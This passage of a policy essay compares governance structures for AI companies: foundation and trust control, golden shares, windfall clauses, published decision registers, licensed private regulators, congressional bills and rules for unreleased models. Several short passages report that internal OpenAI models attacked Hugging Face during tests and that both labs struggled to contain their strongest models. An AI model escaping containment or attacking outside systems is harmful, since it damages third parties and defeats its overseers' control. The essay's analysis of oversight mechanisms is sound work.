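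Another difference is how the companies fund their growth. A foundation can keep control of a company fairly easily if the company pays for most of its growth out of profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to prospectus figures cited by Lévesque. Special stock lets a foundation or trust keep its votes while the company sells shares, but the company remains just as dependent on future buyers of its shares.

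The European finding that foundation directors should keep some distance from managers does seem to apply to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation has very little of that distance because its board overlaps with the company's. To learn from foundation-owned companies, OpenAI could start by adding more directors like Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, who serve only the Foundation.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

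The closest older example of guardians who could overrule investors is the independent board of Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that this board could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The independent directors chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees now do.

For about two decades any disagreements stayed private. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. In response, consumers organized boycotts, investors sued, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion.

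In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors and gave the Israeli business the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream, including in the territories Israel controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit during the dispute. Unilever also spun off its ice cream businesses, which protected its own stockholders but passed any remaining risk to the new company's stockholders.

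Fried and Reiter's warning about the guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic rests on this case. According to Governance Intelligence, a publication for corporate governance professionals, critics had mostly worried that such companies would drift toward profit, while Fried and Reiter think the opposite risk has received too little attention.

Their comparison with OpenAI in November 2023 is persuasive up to a point. Fried told Gioino that the directors who dismissed Altman thought he could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but that he is still there, while those directors and several safety-minded researchers are gone. In both cases a board made a decision it was entitled to make, and someone with more practical power got around it. Unilever owned the business affected by the licensing decision, and Microsoft had offered jobs to the people who made OpenAI valuable.

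The financial damage is a weaker criticism. Unilever's shares could have fallen over six months for reasons unrelated to Israel, so not all of the loss should count against the directors. More importantly, a safety board is supposed to cost investors money sometimes. Fried and Reiter are right that the owners lose when it does, but the board exists to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

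The two boards also had different jobs. Ben & Jerry's directors were defending a brand's social values on a divisive political question, and reasonable people disagreed about what those values required. An AI board's members may disagree just as much about the size of a risk, but if they fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they can at least commission tests and compare the results with a limit they set in advance. A board with safety powers could start using them for other causes it favors. Defining in writing what counts as a safety decision reduces that danger, but OpenAI's restructuring agreements define it only loosely.

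Ben & Jerry's and the OpenAI Foundation also differ in who loses money when directors make mistakes. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, so its independent directors could impose large costs on a parent company whose soap and food businesses they weren't responsible for. The OpenAI Foundation's own stake loses value when its directors make a costly mistake, which should make them less reckless than Fried and Reiter fear.

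Fried does not think OpenAI's restructuring solved the problem. He argues that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He concedes that the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", partly because nearly all of them also sit on the company's board, but he wants the structure to work under successors who may be less agreeable. He also thinks the company might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreements if the structure made it hard to list OpenAI at a good price. Critics who fear drift also worry that the agreements might be changed, though they would consider that a defeat.

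He had a higher opinion of Anthropic's structure when investors could still end the trust, because he expected trustees to back off before investors lost patience. Even then, he thought that needing the trustees' agreement could slow a fast-moving business. Such delay only hurts an ordinary company, but it is part of the reason to have trustees at a company that might release something dangerous. Their value then depends on whether they delay the right decisions.

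The Ben & Jerry's case lasted more than 20 years, and Unilever could reverse the worst decision in it by restoring the Israeli license a year later. An AI company cannot recall a model after someone has copied it, and the people guarding the company's mission may have days to decide. Fried says somebody might use Anthropic's structure again if it works for 10 or 15 years, but Altman expects OpenAI to have built superintelligence by then.

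## 2023 to 2026: proposals for checks that the company cannot remove

xAI dropped its public purpose by amending its own charter, OpenAI negotiated away its profit caps, and Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trustees. People who think that no company can bind itself for long want somebody else to hold the crucial power. Their candidates include randomly chosen citizens, licensed private inspectors, national governments and an international agency.

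### A golden share for the public

A golden share has little or no economic value but can outvote all other shares. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an AI company could give one to a purpose trust run by a committee that represents the public. A lottery could pick a representative sample of people for the committee, or stakeholders could elect its members.

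OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T stock closely resemble this idea, but most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also run the company, and Anthropic's trustees choose their fellow trustees. A lottery would prevent anyone at the company from influencing who held the power next.

Stockholders do not normally vote on product releases, so the charter would have to list the decisions that need the trust's consent. In the imagined dispute at Anthropic over a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the trustees needed four directors to vote their way, and perhaps a second vote after replacing a director. A committee with a golden share would not need those votes, because it could refuse its consent.

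One objection is that randomly chosen people know little about AI and would get most of their evidence from the company. But juries decide difficult cases after hearing experts from both sides, and a committee with its own budget could hire experts too. Seger and colleagues also propose a compromise in which citizens chosen by lot elect an oversight board from a list of nominees, perhaps put forward by state governors. This would probably produce a more expert board, but having governors choose the nominees would let politicians influence who sits on it.

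The objection that founders have to issue the golden share voluntarily is harder to answer. Even if they do, their researchers can leave for a company without one, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Only a law requiring a golden share at every leading developer in the country would address this, and researchers could still go abroad.

### A share held by the government

A government could hold the golden share instead. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh. At an AI company, a similar share might let the government veto the release of a model that had failed a safety test.

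A government has more staff and expertise than a committee of citizens, but presidents want things besides safety. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to put fewer limits on the use of its model. A veto over releases would not have let the government order Anthropic to agree, but an official who can block a company's next model can trade approval for a favor. A short list of vetoes and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger.

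OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies give the government 5% of their shares. At its early 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion. Taxpayers would share in the profits, but 5% of the votes would not be enough to block a company's decisions, and the government would have a new financial reason to want a risky model released.

### The windfall clause

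A windfall clause is a binding promise to give away profits so large that they amount to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Suppose a company promises half of any annual profit above 1% of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. The threshold is then $1.2 trillion. If the company earns $2 trillion in a year, it owes

50% × ($2 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $400 billion.

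A company that earns $1 trillion owes nothing. This threshold depends on how large the company is relative to everybody else, whereas OpenAI's profit caps depended on how much each investor had put in. No company has come close to earning $1.2 trillion in a year, so the promise costs almost nothing when a company makes it, and founders and investors might accept it early.

Whoever receives the money needs the right to sue for it. A promise to "humanity" would have the same weakness as the fiduciary duty in OpenAI's Charter, so the company would have to sign a contract with a named foundation or a government. Even then, it could avoid declaring a profit by spending its revenue on computing. It could also ask to renegotiate once payment became a real prospect, as OpenAI did with its caps. Payments based on revenue would be harder to avoid, and an outside recipient with no stake in the company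 would have less reason to agree to changes than OpenAI's nonprofit had.

The clause would do very little for safety. The hypothetical company that stood to earn $100 billion from a dangerous release would be far below the threshold and would still release the model. Seger and colleagues list the clause as one way to spread AI's profits, alongside taxation, which has the advantage of not requiring the company's agreement.

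### Publishing who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to start with something they could do within a week. Each would publish two documents:

- A governance map names the people who can stop a training run, a release or an AI agent that is already running. It also names who can override them, and who must hear about it when they do.
- A decision register records each important decision before anyone acts on it. An entry covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards.

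The public would see only a summary of the register. An independent supervisor, once one existed, would read the full entries, including the names of people who had objected, so that junior employees could object safely.

A laboratory's response counts as an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested. A laboratory that has never tested its power to stop must say so.

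After the attack on Hugging Face, a register would have shown who decided in June 2026 that the tests could continue, and whether anyone argued against it. A map would have shown whether the Safety and Security Committee could have halted the tests.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask laboratories to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory starts on the next generation before it has dealt with serious questions about the last. They don't claim that either length of time measures safety.

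Publication alone does not reduce the company's power. An executive could put his own name on the map, fill the register with harmless decisions and carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and treat publication as the first of three steps. The second would be a contract that lets an outside supervisor, paid from a fund shared by all the laboratories, stop certain actions. The third would be a law, because a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move its work to another country.

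They think the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026 are a good start but resemble auditors more than bank supervisors. An auditor can report a problem, while a bank supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend. Even supervisors with strong powers may not use them. Switzerland's regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

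Three of the four people behind this proposal work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in its success. But a laboratory could publish both documents without buying anything from them, and the public would learn something even if it refused.

### OpenAI's calls for outside inspection

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee superintelligence projects. Any project above a certain level of ability or computing power would have to admit inspectors, who could require audits, test its safety and restrict how it used its models. Six months later, OpenAI's board gave way to the company's staff and Microsoft. Such inspectors would have been in a much stronger position than the board because they would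 not have depended on OpenAI's survival.

In 2025, Ball saw no path to an agency like this, because the United States and China were rivals, countries would want to decide for themselves how to use AI, and enforcement might require worldwide surveillance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect missile sites. The largest data centers are about as hard to hide as missile sites, so inspectors could find the most expensive projects. But Ball expected the cost of any given AI ability to fall about tenfold within a year. An agency that watched only the largest data centers would therefore miss many projects with the abilities it had worried about a year or two earlier.

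OpenAI publicly advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The federal government later became more worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate advanced AI.

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal rules is more modest. Private assessors would examine the most advanced models, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee a binding requirement on developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the plan's requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. The institute also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories and government assessors might be faster and more independent. OpenAI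 accepts that developers should be liable for severe harm, but it states this only as a principle and leaves the difficult details to others.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman called in early December 2026 for standards to keep people "in control of the future". These appeals deserve some credit, because few ordinary companies ask to be inspected. But they place little burden on OpenAI until a legislature acts on them, and OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 when the state was considering it.

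### Licensed private regulators

Ball thinks government is too slow to regulate AI directly and that courts are badly suited to it. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private regulators, which would have to prove their expertise and their independence from the industry. An AI developer could then choose one, meet its safety standards and submit to an annual audit.

In exchange, victims could no longer sue the developer when a customer misused its model. Ball compares this to phone scams, whose victims can't sue the phone company. He fears that without this protection, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

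Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, which would strip all of its clients of their protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore avoid a regulator that was popular with careless ones. This should work if the developers are spread among several regulators. If all the leading developers chose the same one, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and the commission might not dare.

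The scheme is also voluntary. A company that disliked every regulator could stay out and risk being sued instead. That risk is too weak a deterrent for a company that might do far more damage than it could pay for.

Ball's idea has some support around Congress. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" when he praised the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

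### The bills before Congress

In December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
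| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, introduced the original version on July 23, seven weeks after a broader discussion draft appeared. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by December.

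The MONITOR Act would go further by making advanced AI a licensed industry. Its sponsor had argued in September that the law should require every company to accept independent monitors (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Hashim and colleagues think the approval requirement would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

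They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. The bill would require developers to meet government standards and make them liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved and require a certain level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

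Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". This is close to the opposite of the idea behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures.

The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the delayed measures would apply from about July 2028, a year and a half after the date by which Altman expects OpenAI to have AGI.

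Other authorities are acting faster, but with weaker measures. The White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Companies are also trying to shape the law that will govern them. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological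 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and the law would override some state laws.

Anthropic called these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because the invented company's model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster at some unknown time, and its lawyers would argue that this was not imminent.

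Anthropic proposed limits on the government's power over its products, despite its trust and its founders' control. Some limits are reasonable, since officials can misuse a broad power to block models. But Anthropic asked for a weaker check than its critics did, and one might have expected a company whose structure is meant to put the public first to ask for a stronger one.

### Public ownership and a joint laboratory

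A government could also buy or build the leading laboratory and run it as a public body. Nobody would then own shares that might lose value because of a delay, and taxes could replace the investor money that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on. Ministers would appoint the laboratory's leaders, and voters could eventually replace the ministers.

But public owners have their own reasons to hurry, including military rivalry and national pride, and they may be reluctant to supervise themselves. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics objected that it could not do both jobs properly, and in 1974 Congress split it up and created a separate safety regulator. For the same reason, a public AI laboratory would still need an independent regulator of the kind that the bills in Congress would create.

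Several governments could instead share a laboratory. In their 2023 essay, OpenAI's leaders mentioned an international project that many existing efforts would join. If it included all the main competitors, none would lose its lead by waiting, which no change to a single company can achieve. But the project would also concentrate enormous power, and a country that stayed outside could keep racing.

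Seger and colleagues discuss a narrower version devoted to safety research. They compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor. Countries would share the cost and the findings, while companies continued to build the models. The safety research could spread dangerous knowledge, and companies might cut their own safety work because somebody else was doing it. Seger and colleagues would restrict membership, protect sensitive information and give company researchers joint appointments. Such a laboratory is much easier to imagine than one that builds superintelligence, but it could advise the companies without being able to stop them.

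### Models that never leave the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen sources. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

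OpenAI told her that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face during internal tests, which supports Anthropic's point.

A law that applies only to releases could even make matters worse. A company could avoid inspection by not releasing its best model, and still use that model to build the next one. The company would give up some revenue, but its rivals would learn less about what the model could do.

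The proposals differ a great deal here:

- The SAFE AI Act covers internal models most clearly, because government evaluators would test them before a company used them internally as well as before release.
- The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies when a company wants to release a model, so it might come too late.
- Ball would have regulators oversee the whole company, internal models included. But his main reward is protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse, which is worth nothing for a model that has no customers. He would keep companies liable for harm that their internal models do to outsiders.
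- Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor could stop a very large training run, or stop agents from working outside a closed test environment.
- A golden share would cover internal models only if the charter said so, more clearly than OpenAI's restructuring agreements do.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) designed a system for internal models, which he considers among the least regulated. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on developers before a powerful model goes on sale, but it mostly does not cover models that a company never intends to sell. Mehta would have laboratories report dangerous findings to a government office, which would pass them to expert teams with plans already prepared.

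He would also calculate how much caution each model requires, much as bank regulators make banks with riskier loans hold more capital. One of his scores multiplies three numbers:

risk = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model sealed off from the outside world has a reach of 0, so its risk score would be 0 no matter how powerful it was. But containment can fail, as it did with the models that attacked Hugging Face. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for any very capable model.

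Another score counts hours of safety testing but gives more weight to independent testers with better access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent tester count as 200 if the tester can only send the model questions, and as the full 1,000 if the tester has full access to the model's internals. This is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the companies, although both scores depend on estimates that a company could try to influence. Participation would also be voluntary at first, because the agencies he has in mind cannot demand such reports.

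### Power in the hands of the state

All the stronger proposals give more power to governments, and a government that controls superintelligence could be more dangerous than a company that does. A government already has an army, police and courts. If it also had the most capable AI, it might no longer need soldiers, officials or workers who could refuse its orders. Citizens can also stop using a company's products more easily than they can leave their country.

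Supporters of regulation can answer that the power to stop a company is much less dangerous than the power to command it. Rosenbacke and colleagues' collection of older safeguards includes the veto of the Roman tribunes, who could block official actions but could not run the government. Similarly, under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators could test a model and the Commerce Secretary could block it, but neither could order a company to build one. Public ownership would give the government both powers, which makes it the riskiest of these proposals in a country with weak courts and elections.

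The separation is incomplete, because officials who decide which models are safe also decide, in effect, which companies succeed. They could approve a friendly company's model while finding problems with a critic's. Written reasons, appeals to a court and testers who don't report to politicians would make this favoritism harder. Leaving stronger state laws in force would also help, because a president who protected a favored company could not stop California from suing it.

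None of these protections deals well with a government that wants a dangerous model for itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that AI used for defense and intelligence carries the greatest risk of permanent damage, and that the public is least likely to see its records. They would let officials keep the contents of a decision register secret, but not its existence. Legislatures could enforce this by refusing to fund programs that kept no register.
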